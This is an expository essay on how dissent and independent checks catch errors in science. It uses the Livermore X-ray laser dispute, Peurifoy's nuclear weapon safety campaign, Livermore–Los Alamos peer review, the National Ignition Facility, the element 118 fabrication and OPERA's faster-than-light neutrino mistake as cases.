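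The comparison has limits. The auditors used the managers' statements as their standard and did not try to determine whether either side was correct, so two exaggerated statements would have counted as a match. They did not look for official versions of the desk-sized laser claim, and they found no manager who had given a date for Super-Excalibur, as Teller had. Managers did not begin mentioning its brightness goal to officials until shortly after Teller's letters. Woodruff's position also shifted with his audience. In early 1985 he wrote in a draft circulated within Livermore that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", but the version he sent to the Department of Energy omitted this.

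Woodruff seems to have been right on the main technical question. George Miller, who succeeded him, told the auditors in 1988 that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't. The government cut the programme's budget sharply that year, cancelled its last planned test in 1992 and never built the weapon. The programme may have ended for lack of money before tests could show whether the laser would work, but Teller had described it as nearly ready.

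### The attack on the review

In early 1989 the review came under attack. Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, writes that five of the eight scientists interviewed said the auditors had misrepresented them. Livermore officials had seen a draft before publication, and Wood had supplied the most extensive comments, but Woodruff never received a copy. Livermore then hired one of the three auditors at a much higher salary. Hardman is openly hostile to the laboratory and relies partly on the papers of a professor who campaigned against it. He also writes that Woodruff was demoted before he resigned, when the demotion came afterward. The auditors wrote that they had discussed their results with both Woodruff and Livermore and that everyone had "generally concurred".

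Representative Pete Stark called the review "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked the agency to retract it, but the agency refused. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, it replied that some scientists might have changed their opinions since, but that it had "accurately reported what we were told at the time". It is hard to say who was right without the interview notes. The complaint affects only part of the review, though, because the comparison of statements relied on documents, including Woodruff's own memorandum.

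Another congressman, John Dingell, opened an inquiry into whether Teller had oversold the laser and whether the auditors had covered it up. His staff visited Livermore in March 1989. They complained that university lawyers had harassed laboratory employees before and during interviews and had threatened the investigators, according to a separate item in The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. The university denied all of it in a 36-page reply.

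The university was in an awkward position because the people complaining about Livermore's management were its own employees. That November, a faculty committee published the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) on the two weapons laboratories. Seven of the eight members found that running the laboratories did not meet the committee's criteria for public service, which included consistency with the university's commitment to freedom of expression. The committee was judging the university's overall role in running the laboratories rather than Woodruff's case, and six members wanted the university to give them up.

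### Bombs in a fire

Peurifoy worried about a more ordinary danger, that a fire or crash might set off a weapon. In a nuclear weapon, an electrical system detonates conventional high explosive around a plutonium core. Until the late 1960s, designers had not fully considered what a fire or crash might do to that system. Heat can char a circuit board until it conducts electricity, or melt solder that then reconnects a broken circuit. A fire on a bomber might therefore produce a firing signal that nobody had ordered. Even without a nuclear explosion, the high explosive could detonate and scatter plutonium, as happened in bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

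In 1968 the military set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a warhead would go off in an accident. By 1972, Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had a way to meet that limit. It enclosed the critical electrical parts behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links, that block stray current. One closes only on a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses motion that fits the weapon's flight. If an accident has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating each switch, the chance of defeating both is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

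That multiplication works only if the switches fail independently. A very hot fire might destroy both, so the designers added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the switches. A second improvement was insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off in a crash but holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

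### The 1974 warning and the years of delay

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. After reading the accident reports, he required the new electrical system in all new designs. He also said that nobody could go on presuming the bombs already in service were safe, though he didn't say they were unsafe. His superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed, but when the two briefed Sandia's other managers in February 1974, most did not. Opponents argued that a recall would imply Sandia had been wrong for years, that newer weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the laboratory should spend its research money on new work.

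An AEC official they briefed that April was no more receptive, so Fowler put the warning in a letter to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's military applications division. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* gives the letter's subject as "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Fowler recommended that the government modify or retire many of those weapons. Peurifoy later said that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem.

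The armed services could still delay changes to older weapons, because they cared most about having weapons ready to use and new weapons were funded first. The engineer Stan Spray took burned circuit boards to briefings and showed what heat did to a weapon's wiring. A colleague, William Stevens, estimated that more than 5,000 people outside Sandia saw these briefings between 1975 and 1990. Many seemed persuaded, but the old weapons stayed in service. Peurifoy had more success with new weapons, partly because he refused to approve designs that lacked the safety system.

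Much of this story comes from Peurifoy and his allies. Stevens, for instance, wrote a history of the effort in 2001, which the National Security Archive (2022) got declassified. But official reviewers who had no part in the campaign confirmed the delay. In 1985, a presidential task group complained that Sandia had identified technical fixes in 1973 but the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

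Peurifoy's campaign finally made progress when people outside Sandia took it up. In 1988 he served on a federal safety review and helped recruit its chairman, Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked in the White House. The review warned that "attention to safety has waned". The next year Peurifoy met Senator John Glenn for half an hour during Glenn's visit to Sandia, and Glenn raised the matter with the energy secretary. Peurifoy then became an important source for a series of articles in the *Washington Post* in 1990. That June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, removed the SRAM-A nuclear missile from bombers that stood ready for take-off.

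### The Drell panel

Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to examine the safety of the whole arsenal. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), supported most of Peurifoy's case. At the start of 1990, more than two decades after the military set its limit, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical safety system, and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive. People had been raising concerns about the SRAM-A since 1974, but the panel noted that the missile came off alert only after the public learned of the problem.

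The panel also had evidence that nobody had in 1974. In the three years before its review, faster computers had let scientists simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two. These simulations showed that for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than scientists had believed.

Drell's panel praised the armed services and did not think the arsenal had been run carelessly. It pointed out that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. That record is reassuring, but there were too few serious accidents for it to show that the risk was below one in a million. Stevens later wrote that such risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". If so, Peurifoy was right that nobody could presume the old weapons were safe, but it is also impossible to say how close any of them came to exploding.

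Several of the panel's recommendations dealt with how critics get heard. It wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof in any dispute. It proposed "Red Teams" to challenge each design, with no members from the team developing that weapon. If a Red Team and the designers could not agree, the Red Team could take the dispute as far as the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted the directors of the three weapons laboratories to have direct access to both secretaries. Existing safety groups had a built-in conflict of interest, because the service that would use the weapon always chaired them and most members usually reported to it.

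### Why Peurifoy got further

Rank doesn't explain the difference, since Woodruff, as an associate director, was probably more senior in 1983 than Peurifoy had been in 1974. His seniority may even have hurt him, because he had to promote the laser as well as judge it, and his own hopeful statements later made him look inconsistent. Livermore also had a lot to lose by contradicting its most effective promoter, since missile defence work accounted for up to 20 percent of its yearly budget of $870 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab*.

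The attitude of each man's superior mattered more. Fowler signed and sent the 1974 warning although most of Sandia's management disagreed, so later reviewers could cite its concerns. Batzel kept Woodruff's corrections inside the laboratory, so officials had Teller's claims in writing but heard Woodruff's doubts mostly in conversation. Reviewers of Woodruff's case found unsent letters and a memorandum that partly agreed with Teller.

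Peurifoy's evidence was also easier to show people. A general with no training in physics could look at a burned circuit board and see the problem. Woodruff was arguing about how likely an untested weapon was to work, a question on which well-informed colleagues disagreed. Woodruff also faced a famous opponent with access to the President, while Peurifoy mainly faced officials who wanted to spend the money on something else.

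Secrecy limited both men, and in both cases Congress acted after information reached the press. In the outside reviews that followed, the auditors in Woodruff's case checked whether Teller's statements resembled the laboratory's, while Drell's panel, which could see secret designs, assessed whether the weapons were safe. If a similar panel had judged Super-Excalibur in 1985, Woodruff might have had the independent support he lacked.

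Neither man opposed nuclear weapons, unlike James Doyle, a political scientist who lost his job at Los Alamos after publishing an article that called for abolishing them. The Center for Public Integrity investigated Doyle's case. Even so, Peurifoy's campaign had repercussions for him and Fowler. He said Fowler suffered abuse over the letter, and he himself reportedly got a poor performance rating in 1989, after nearly four decades at Sandia. If he had resigned after two years, as Woodruff did, his case would probably look like another failure.

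He was also lucky with his timing, because by 1990 the Cold War was ending and the military could do without many of its older weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retirements did much to resolve the Drell panel's concerns. The panel's doubts about the Trident II submarine missile were harder to resolve, because the missile was new and the Navy wanted to keep it. Its designers had chosen the more sensitive explosive in 1983 to preserve its range and firepower, and the panel could only recommend that the government review that choice.

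## Does a rival laboratory catch what insiders miss or cannot say?

The Drell panel wanted Red Teams because people outside a design team may notice what its members overlook and have less to lose by pointing it out. A second laboratory can do the same job on a larger scale. For example, some of the physicists who found problems with Livermore's X-ray laser came from Los Alamos. How much a rival helps depends largely on whether the two laboratories make the same mistakes.

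### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each of two laboratories has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular error. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent.

Now suppose that half of each laboratory's misses come from an assumption they share, such as a faulty table of data that both use.

1. The shared assumption hides the error from both laboratories 15 percent of the time.
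2. In the other 85 percent of cases, each laboratory can still miss the error for its own reasons. To bring its total to 30 percent, the chance of this must be 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6 percent.
3. Both miss the error for their own reasons in 0.85 × 0.176 × 0.176, or about 2.6 percent of all cases.
4. Adding 15 and 2.6 gives 17.6, so both laboratories miss the error about 18 percent of the time.

The second laboratory is still useful, but the shared assumption has doubled the failure rate. A third laboratory with the same assumption would lower it only to about 15.5 percent, whereas three independent laboratories would all miss the error less than 3 percent of the time. Once two groups are checking, making their methods more different is usually better than adding another group.

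These figures hold only if a laboratory that notices an error says so and somebody acts on it. They also leave out false alarms. If each of the two laboratories has a 10 percent chance of judging a sound design to be flawed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

### Livermore and Los Alamos

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Edward Teller believed that Los Alamos was not trying hard enough to build a hydrogen bomb. According to the Washington Monthly, he and Ernest Lawrence persuaded Congress to create a second design laboratory, which opened at Livermore in September 1952. They mainly wanted faster progress, not a check on Los Alamos's work. The magazine says historians credit the competition with producing the hydrogen bomb sooner. But Los Alamos built the device that the United States tested two months after Livermore opened, so the rivalry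 probably mattered more for later weapons.

Checks between Los Alamos and Livermore became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. The laboratories then had to rely on computer simulations that they could not confirm by setting off a bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), they use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If both get similar results, they have more reason to trust them, and if not, they look for the cause. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of them with outsiders.

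Under one procedure, begun in 2008, each laboratory's director asks a team at the other laboratory to assess weapons that the director's own laboratory is responsible for. The team uses its own models and reports only to the director who requested the assessment. Since no funding depends on the result, neither laboratory has much reason to hide or exaggerate a weakness.

An earlier contest, a design study for a new warhead called the Reliable Replacement Warhead, had gone worse. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting attended by defence officials. The criticism improved both designs but left lasting resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the agency that oversees them. The committee thought the teams should have had a chance to answer technical criticism before facing their customers.

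The National Academies committee judged peer review at the weapons laboratories "healthy and robust". It based this partly on examples the laboratories supplied, which can't show how many errors everyone missed. Two of the best examples involved people from outside the American weapons laboratories. In one, a British reviewer found a mathematical error in a safety signal after Sandia's own reviews had missed it. In the other, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages until someone who had worked with nuclear fuel, but never on weapons, suggested a better way to study it. The outsiders' unfamiliar backgrounds seem to have helped in both cases.

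Rivals also raise false alarms. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed Los Alamos's W88 warhead and advised against building it, calling the design unsafe. The Washington Monthly says Livermore was wrong. That verdict may be too simple, since the W88 sits on the Trident II missile, whose safety the Drell panel also questioned. Los Alamos took the review as an insult.

### The National Ignition Facility

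The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a stadium-sized laser at Livermore that fires 192 beams at a target holding a capsule of hydrogen fuel about 2 millimetres wide. Its goal was ignition, meaning fusion that releases more energy than the laser delivers. The government wanted it mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without testing them.

Scientists at other laboratories criticised NIF early. In May 1997 Rick Spielman, a fusion scientist at Sandia, said that the project had had almost no internal technical peer review and that Livermore had essentially picked the panel that reviewed it. Robert Peurifoy, by then retired from Sandia, called NIF "worthless" for maintaining the arsenal. That year Michael Campbell, who ran Livermore's laser programmes, answered a hostile editorial with *Switch "on" the National Ignition Facility*, which cited six reviews by independent experts since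 1990, all recommending that the project go ahead.

The main problem came to light inside Livermore, and the laboratory kept it there. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) gives the sequence:

- **December 1998:** An engineer told the laser director that NIF would run $100 million to $400 million over budget and finish 12 to 18 months late.
- **14 March 1999:** About two dozen senior NIF officials agreed with the engineer.
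- **29 March:** An outside contractor reported that NIF was by far the best-managed government project it had reviewed. None of those officials had shared their concerns with the contractor.
- **9 June:** Livermore's director learned how large the problems were.
- **11 June:** Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that NIF was on budget and on schedule.
- **August:** Richardson found out that it wasn't.

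Many managers told the auditors that they weren't in a position to report problems outside the laboratory. The outside reviews could not make up for their silence. The DOE had told the contractor not to examine the research NIF depended on, and NIF's project manager helped edit the contractor's draft. The laser director had chosen the members of NIF's advisory council, some of whom described themselves as "friendly advisers".

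GAO found that officials at Livermore and the DOE had known from the start that NIF's budget was too low. They accepted it because they thought Congress would refuse to pay more. GAO calculated that the total cost had risen from about $2.1 billion to at least $3.9 billion. Livermore objected to including the cost of developing targets. A spokeswoman said including it was like adding gasoline to the price of a new car, according to Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag* (2000). Workers finished NIF in 2009, seven years later than first planned.

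### What happened when Sandia objected

Richardson promised to pay for the overrun out of the existing weapons budget, so Sandia and Los Alamos stood to lose money. In May 2000 Thomas Hunter, who ran Sandia's weapons programmes, argued in a position paper that NIF's costs would disrupt work at the other laboratories for several years and that the government should settle for fewer than 192 beams. Sandia released the paper, apparently by accident.

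Richardson called the statement "totally out of line" and said he would disregard Hunter's view. Disarmament Diplomacy's *More Troubled Waters for NIF* (2000) reports that Hunter backed down the same day, saying it was not Sandia's role "to second guess the Department of Energy". Sandia's director also apologised, and Park (2000) noted in *What's New* that no Sandia official was available to discuss the matter.

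There may have been an earlier attempt to punish dissent. In *DOE Fusion Managers and Science*, Mueller (1997) refers to a report that a senior DOE official had tried to get Sandia's director removed for being lukewarm about NIF. Mueller, a retired Los Alamos physicist, had no first-hand knowledge of this and was promoting a different kind of laser.

Rivalry gave outsiders better information even when the laboratories' leaders could not speak freely, because some scientists at the rival laboratories spoke in confidence. The head of Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigned against NIF, said that much of its information on the project's technical problems came from confidential interviews at Los Alamos and Sandia, according to Laser Focus World's *DOE takes aim as NIF stumbles*. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, told the Washington Monthly that he would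 go to Los Alamos to learn what was wrong with NIF, and to Livermore to learn what was wrong with a Los Alamos project.

### Were NIF's critics right?

Spielman was right about the reviews. GAO reached much the same conclusion about those it examined, although most of the six that Campbell cited were earlier. Years later, Livermore again appointed an outside committee that reported to the laboratory, and GAO recommended that the committee report to the government instead, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility*.

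Hunter's worry about money was reasonable. GAO agreed that the overrun could harm other weapons programmes and found that the DOE had not worked out which ones to cut. A senior Los Alamos official told the auditors that 48 beams would be enough for about 80 percent of the necessary experiments. Building only 48 would have saved money but almost certainly ruled out ignition, which took all 192.

Critics who said the National Ignition Facility (NIF) would never achieve ignition were wrong, though they seemed right for two decades. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made that prediction in Physics Today's *NIF Moves Forward Amid Controversy* (2001). Livermore had expected ignition by 2003, but a dedicated ignition campaign ended in 2012 after reaching only about a tenth of the necessary conditions. Physics Today's *Independent review confirms National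 Ignition Facility problems* (2013) reported that reviewers blamed, among other things, trouble compressing the fuel evenly.

On 5 December 2022 NIF finally produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). That was still the record in March 2026. These figures exclude the electricity used to run the laser, about 300 megajoules for the 2022 shot.

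Some Los Alamos scientists had told GAO that NIF had a 50 percent chance of igniting. One success can't show whether that was a good estimate, but it was more useful than either Livermore's confidence or Cochran's flat denial.

The critics were partly right about the optics. Cochran and Stephen Bodner, who had directed laser fusion research at the Naval Research Laboratory, expected the laser to damage its own final lenses. In *NIF's Value Questioned, Affirmed*, Bodner (2001) also noted that Livermore had cut its goals for its previous big laser, Nova, from 9–10 kilojoules per beam to 4–7 within a year. NIF has exceeded its design energy of 1.8 megajoules, so damage did not make the laser unworkable. But in *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported that damage to the optics had forced operators to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules, and that delays in funding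 repairs had contributed. In 2000 the DOE had called the lenses a problem of "economics", since they could always be replaced, and this has proved roughly correct.

Peurifoy's claim that NIF was worthless for maintaining the arsenal looks too strong. According to Brunton, Livermore recently used an ignition experiment to help certify that a new warhead, the W87-1, could survive hostile conditions. It is harder to say whether that kind of evidence justifies NIF's cost, because nobody knows what Sandia and Los Alamos would have achieved with the money.

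### Element 118

NIF was too expensive for another American laboratory to build a second one as a check. But other laboratories could repeat the experiment in which a team of 15 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California said it had made element 118. The team announced the result in June 1999, after firing krypton nuclei at a lead target. It reported three chains of radioactive decay, each beginning with an atom of the new element.

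Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan tried the experiment and found nothing. Berkeley's own first attempt to repeat it also failed. These failures raised doubts about the original result but could not disprove it, because atoms of the kind it reported are so rare that an honest repeat might miss them through bad luck or a slightly different beam energy.

In 2001 Berkeley tried again, and Victor Ninov, who had done the original analysis, reported another decay chain. This time colleagues looked for it in the raw data and could not find it. They then checked the 1999 recordings and found that the original three chains were missing too. The team withdrew its claim that July. A committee set up by the laboratory concluded that Ninov had fabricated data, and Berkeley dismissed him in 2002. He denied doing anything wrong.

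Ninov's 14 co-authors could have made the same check in 1999, and the investigators were astonished that none of them had traced the three chains behind the paper's main finding back to the raw data before publishing. The co-authors worked from the events Ninov had selected because he was the team member who knew how to use the analysis software. He was also a respected specialist who had come from GSI, the German laboratory that had discovered several heavy elements.

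GSI then re-examined its own data from Ninov's time there and found two more false decay chains. Its discoveries still stood because other events supported them, but its scientists had also missed the problem for years. In this case, both laboratories were vulnerable because they trusted the same person.

Rival laboratories made Berkeley doubt its claim to have made element 118, and people with access to the raw data found out why the claim was wrong. A team from Livermore and the Russian laboratory at Dubna later made the element by a different method, and the international chemistry union recognised that discovery in 2015.

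### The mass of the W boson

A rival's measurement can also show that somebody has made a mistake without showing who. The W boson is a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, predicts its mass from other measurements. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration published a very precise value, using data from an accelerator at Fermilab, near Chicago, that had closed in 2011. The value was about seven standard deviations above the prediction, far too large a difference to attribute to chance. Two CERN collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, published their own values in 2024.

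| | W boson mass (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction used by CDF | 80,357 | 6 |
| CDF (2022) | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS (2024) | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS (2024) | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CDF and CMS differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty on that difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or about 13.7 MeV, so the gap is more than five times as large. At least one has very probably made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty.

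CDF's measurement of the W boson's mass is more likely to be wrong than those of ATLAS and CMS, which agree with each other and with the theory. Their agreement is a little weaker as evidence than that of two independent measurements, because ATLAS and CMS use the same accelerator and rely on similar models of how quarks move inside the proton, so they could share an error. But an earlier measurement by DØ, CDF's neighbour at Fermilab, was also well below CDF's value.

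Physicists have good reason to distrust the CDF value, but error correction is incomplete because nobody has identified a fault in CDF's analysis and the collaboration has not withdrawn its result. By contrast, members of OPERA, an experiment that reported faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011, traced their error to a loose cable. CDF's physicists can reanalyse their old data, but they can't collect new data to test a suspected fault.

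### What a second laboratory costs

Keeping two weapons-design laboratories means paying for two sets of specialists and guarding nuclear material at two sites. The Overskei report, a government review of the weapons complex, took no position on merging them. According to the Washington Monthly, some members of its task force privately favoured a merger, which would probably have closed Livermore. A merger would have saved money but ended the arrangement in which each laboratory checks the other's work with different codes.

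Some errors can be caught without a second laboratory. At Berkeley, a second person analysing the raw data would have caught the false decay chains for a tiny fraction of what three other countries spent running the experiment. A second analysis would not have been enough if the detector had been faulty. It makes sense to try the cheap checks first and save duplicate machines for errors that only new data can reveal.

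Rivalry also turns easily into lobbying. The Los Angeles Times' *Livermore's Hope for Giant Laser Ignites Protests* reported that California politicians liked NIF in 1994 because they expected it to bring federal money to the state. Sandia and Los Alamos had the opposite interest, since extra money for NIF might come from their own programmes. This gave them a reason to look for NIF's weaknesses, but also to exaggerate them. Spielman's complaint about the reviews was more useful than Peurifoy's dismissal of the whole project, partly because auditors could check the complaint.

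The laboratories are also becoming more alike. The National Academies committee reported concern that Los Alamos and Livermore could lose their independence as staff move between them and the government encourages them to share codes. It recommended that they keep using different methods. In the earlier arithmetic, sharing codes raises the chance that both laboratories miss an error from 9 percent towards 18 percent.

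A laboratory that uses different codes from its rivals is still open to pressure from its owner. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all depend on the DOE for money, and Richardson treated Sandia's criticism as disloyalty. The British reviewer and the nuclear-fuel specialist had less at stake. A rival with different methods may be enough to catch technical errors, but when the sponsor has already committed to a project, critics need funding the sponsor doesn't control.

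## How do physics collaborations of hundreds or thousands handle disagreement?

Sandia's managers were criticising the department they depended on for money. Members of a large physics collaboration are usually safer, since the collaboration doesn't employ them. But they share one detector and one set of data, and they normally publish as a single group. When they disagree, they have to persuade each other, outvote the minority, or publish without some members' names.

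### From analysis to author list

Procedures differ between collaborations, but a result usually goes through five stages:

1. A small group, often including doctoral students, analyses the data and writes up its methods for colleagues. At BaBar, an experiment in California, the name for such a report was BaBar Analysis Document, or BAD. According to Sekula's *Ghost World*, it recorded the missteps as well as the steps.
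2. Internal referees who did not do the analysis question the group and ask for more checks. The Fermilab collaboration CDF called them "godparents".
3. The whole collaboration can comment on a draft. Members may ask the group to define a symbol, justify a method or explain why a simulated curve doesn't line up with the data.
4. The collaboration approves the result, which CDF called "blessing" it. Only then may members show it to outsiders.
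5. The paper goes to a journal with a common author list, usually in alphabetical order.

A collaboration's author list normally includes every qualified member, because somebody who spent ten years building a detector contributed to every result from it. A name on the paper therefore doesn't show that the person checked the analysis. Members generally have to ask to be left off, so a missing name is more informative, but readers can't learn why from the paper.

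Collaborations generally forbid members to present unapproved results or their own private analysis of unreleased data. They have less control over the opinions members express. Physicists who have taken their names off a paper sometimes explain why to reporters, and members can publish theories about a released result under their own names.

Researchers who have watched physicists at work found that much of the arguing happens in conversation. Sharon Traweek's *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), a study of laboratories in California and Japan, describes how physicists build reputations and judge one another's work largely by talking. Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), based on years of observation at CERN, describes experiments coordinated through constant meetings and reports, with few direct orders. Individuals largely disappear as authors, and the collaboration as a whole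 takes responsibility for the result.

On both accounts, a finished paper is a poor guide to how much its authors argued. A system that relies on talk probably also favours people others already know. A student and a famous professor may have the same right to comment on a draft, but colleagues are more likely to act on the professor's doubts. This falls short of Helen Longino's condition that nobody's view should prevail through rank alone.

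### Blind analysis

Physicists also try to keep their expectations from biasing their results. Suppose earlier experiments put some quantity at 100, and a new analysis gives 107. The analyst looks for mistakes, fixes one and gets 103, then fixes another, gets 100 and stops looking. Both corrections may be right, but the analyst misses any remaining mistakes whose correction would move the answer away from 100.

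Blind analysis prevents this by making analysts fix their method before they see the result. Some teams add a secret number to the result and subtract it only at the end. Others hide the part of the data where a signal would appear and test their methods on simulated data. When they are satisfied, they "open the box" and see the result.

Blind analysis, which hides the result until the analysis method is fixed, stops people from steering towards the answer they want. It doesn't catch a broken instrument or a wrong number in the calculation, because neither depends on what the analysts hope to find. The protection also ends once the result is revealed, and from then on people check a surprising result much harder than an expected one.

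### OPERA's early neutrinos

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, nearly massless particles that rarely interact with matter, after CERN sent them 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust. In early 2011 its physicists noticed that the neutrinos seemed to arrive sooner than light would have, which would contradict Einstein's special theory of relativity.

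The team had done the analysis blind. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, explain that they first used out-of-date settings from 2006, which left out several known delays. (CNGS is the beam from CERN to Gran Sasso.) With these settings, the neutrinos appeared to arrive an absurd 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. Once the team had measured the distance and all the delays, it applied corrections of 987.8 nanoseconds and opened the box:

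1,048.5 − 987.8 = 60.7 nanoseconds early

The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from the equipment and calibration was 7.4. Together these give √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds. The result was therefore six standard deviations from the speed of light, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

One of the delays was the time a GPS signal took to travel down an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. The paper gave this delay as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond, but during the experiment it was about 73 nanoseconds longer. Blinding could not reveal the error, because the figure was equally wrong before and after the team unblinded the result.

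### The members who would not sign

OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, had his colleagues check the equipment and software from spring until September, and then news of the result leaked. Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics* reports that a large majority of the collaboration voted to announce it. Ereditato later said of the few who voted against it, "they were right, eventually, kudos." On 23 September 2011 the team presented the result at CERN as an "anomaly", not a discovery.

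Fifteen members, some of whom wanted more time for checks, kept their names off the paper. The Manitoban's *Up to speed* repeats unnamed sources' complaints to *Science* magazine that the experimental procedure was poor and that other members had independently checked only a "small fraction" of the analysis, which Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator, had led.

Critics outside OPERA pointed out that CERN's pulses each lasted 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could tell whether a particular neutrino had left at the start of a pulse or the end. OPERA had instead compared the overall shape of the pulses with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos. CERN then sent pulses lasting only 3 nanoseconds, and the 20 neutrinos OPERA recorded from them also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

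This persuaded some of the doubters. Reich's *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* reports that Caren Hagner of the University of Hamburg, who had not signed in September, said other groups within OPERA had now repeated the statistical analysis. She still wanted the team to check the timing with another part of the detector. She was right to trust the statistics, which were not the problem. But the new test used the same fibre and clock as the original, so it could not reveal a fault in either.

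Accounts conflict on how many of the members who had declined to sign later did so. Autiero said that most of them had. Overbye (2011), in *Scientists Report Second Sighting of Faster-Than-Light Neutrinos*, quotes Ereditato, the collaboration's spokesperson, as saying, "They all signed." *Science* reported that four of the original fifteen had signed and that four other members had newly refused. That left 180 signers and 15 non-signers, according to Zientzia.eus' *OPERA project researchers confirm that neutrinos move faster than light*. The count in *Science* is more specific and less flattering to the collaboration, so it is probably closer to the truth. If so, about 8 percent of the members still refused to sign when Ereditato described them as unanimous.

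### The cable, the clock and the vote

CERN's beam stopped for the winter, which let the team take the timing system apart. In December 2011 the team found that a poorly connected fibre was delaying the GPS signal by about 73 nanoseconds. This made OPERA's clock run late, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The connection let through so little light that the receiver took longer to respond, whereas Ereditato had expected a bad connection to block a signal completely.

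The master clock was also running fast, by 124 nanoseconds per second, which cancelled part of the error from the cable fault. Reich's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* reports that the two faults together produced an error of about 60 nanoseconds.

The most convincing evidence came from LVD, another detector in the same laboratory. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, sometimes travelled sideways through the mountain and crossed both detectors, which were about 160 metres apart. Physicists compared the times at which OPERA and LVD had recorded the same muons. The difference shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, in August 2008, stayed constant for three years, and shifted back in December 2011, when the OPERA team reconnected the fibre. The two experiments' records had contained evidence of the fault since before OPERA took the neutrino data.

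Other measurements also indicated that the neutrinos did not travel faster than light. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses with a different detector. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) describes how OPERA repeated its measurement with a new beam in May 2012.

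| Measurement | How early the neutrinos arrived (nanoseconds) | Approximate uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA, September 2011 | 60.7 | 10 |
| OPERA, same method after corrections | 6.5 | 11 |
| ICARUS, March 2012 | 0.3 | 10 |
| OPERA, new beam in 2012 | 0.6 | 3 |

In June 2012 CERN (2012) announced that all four Gran Sasso experiments that had timed the neutrino beam, including LVD and Borexino, found speeds consistent with that of light.

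By then OPERA had new leaders. In late March its board, on which each institute had one vote, supported a motion of no confidence by 16 to 13, with several abstentions. The 55 percent majority was short of the two-thirds needed to remove the leadership, but Ereditato and Autiero both resigned within days. Commissariat's *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* cites Luca Stanco, who led OPERA's group in Padua, as saying that many members thought Ereditato had not made it clear enough that the result was preliminary. According to Commissariat's *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (2012), Autiero blamed tensions that had always existed in the collaboration and that media attention had worsened.

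Physicists disagree about whether OPERA should have waited before making its measurement public. In Scientific American's *Faster-than-light neutrinos expose the inner workings of science*, CERN's research director said the collaboration had behaved with "perfect scientific integrity" by opening the measurement to scrutiny. The theoretical physicist Matthew Strassler thought it should have done far more checks first, though he recognised that anything involving Einstein was bound to attract attention.

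The non-signers were right that the result needed more checking. They reportedly objected to the haste and the lack of independent checks, and there is no sign that any of them suspected the cable. Waiting until the winter shutdown would probably have been enough to catch the fault, since the team found it about three months after the announcement. But the leak had made waiting harder, and the announcement brought OPERA the short-pulse beam.

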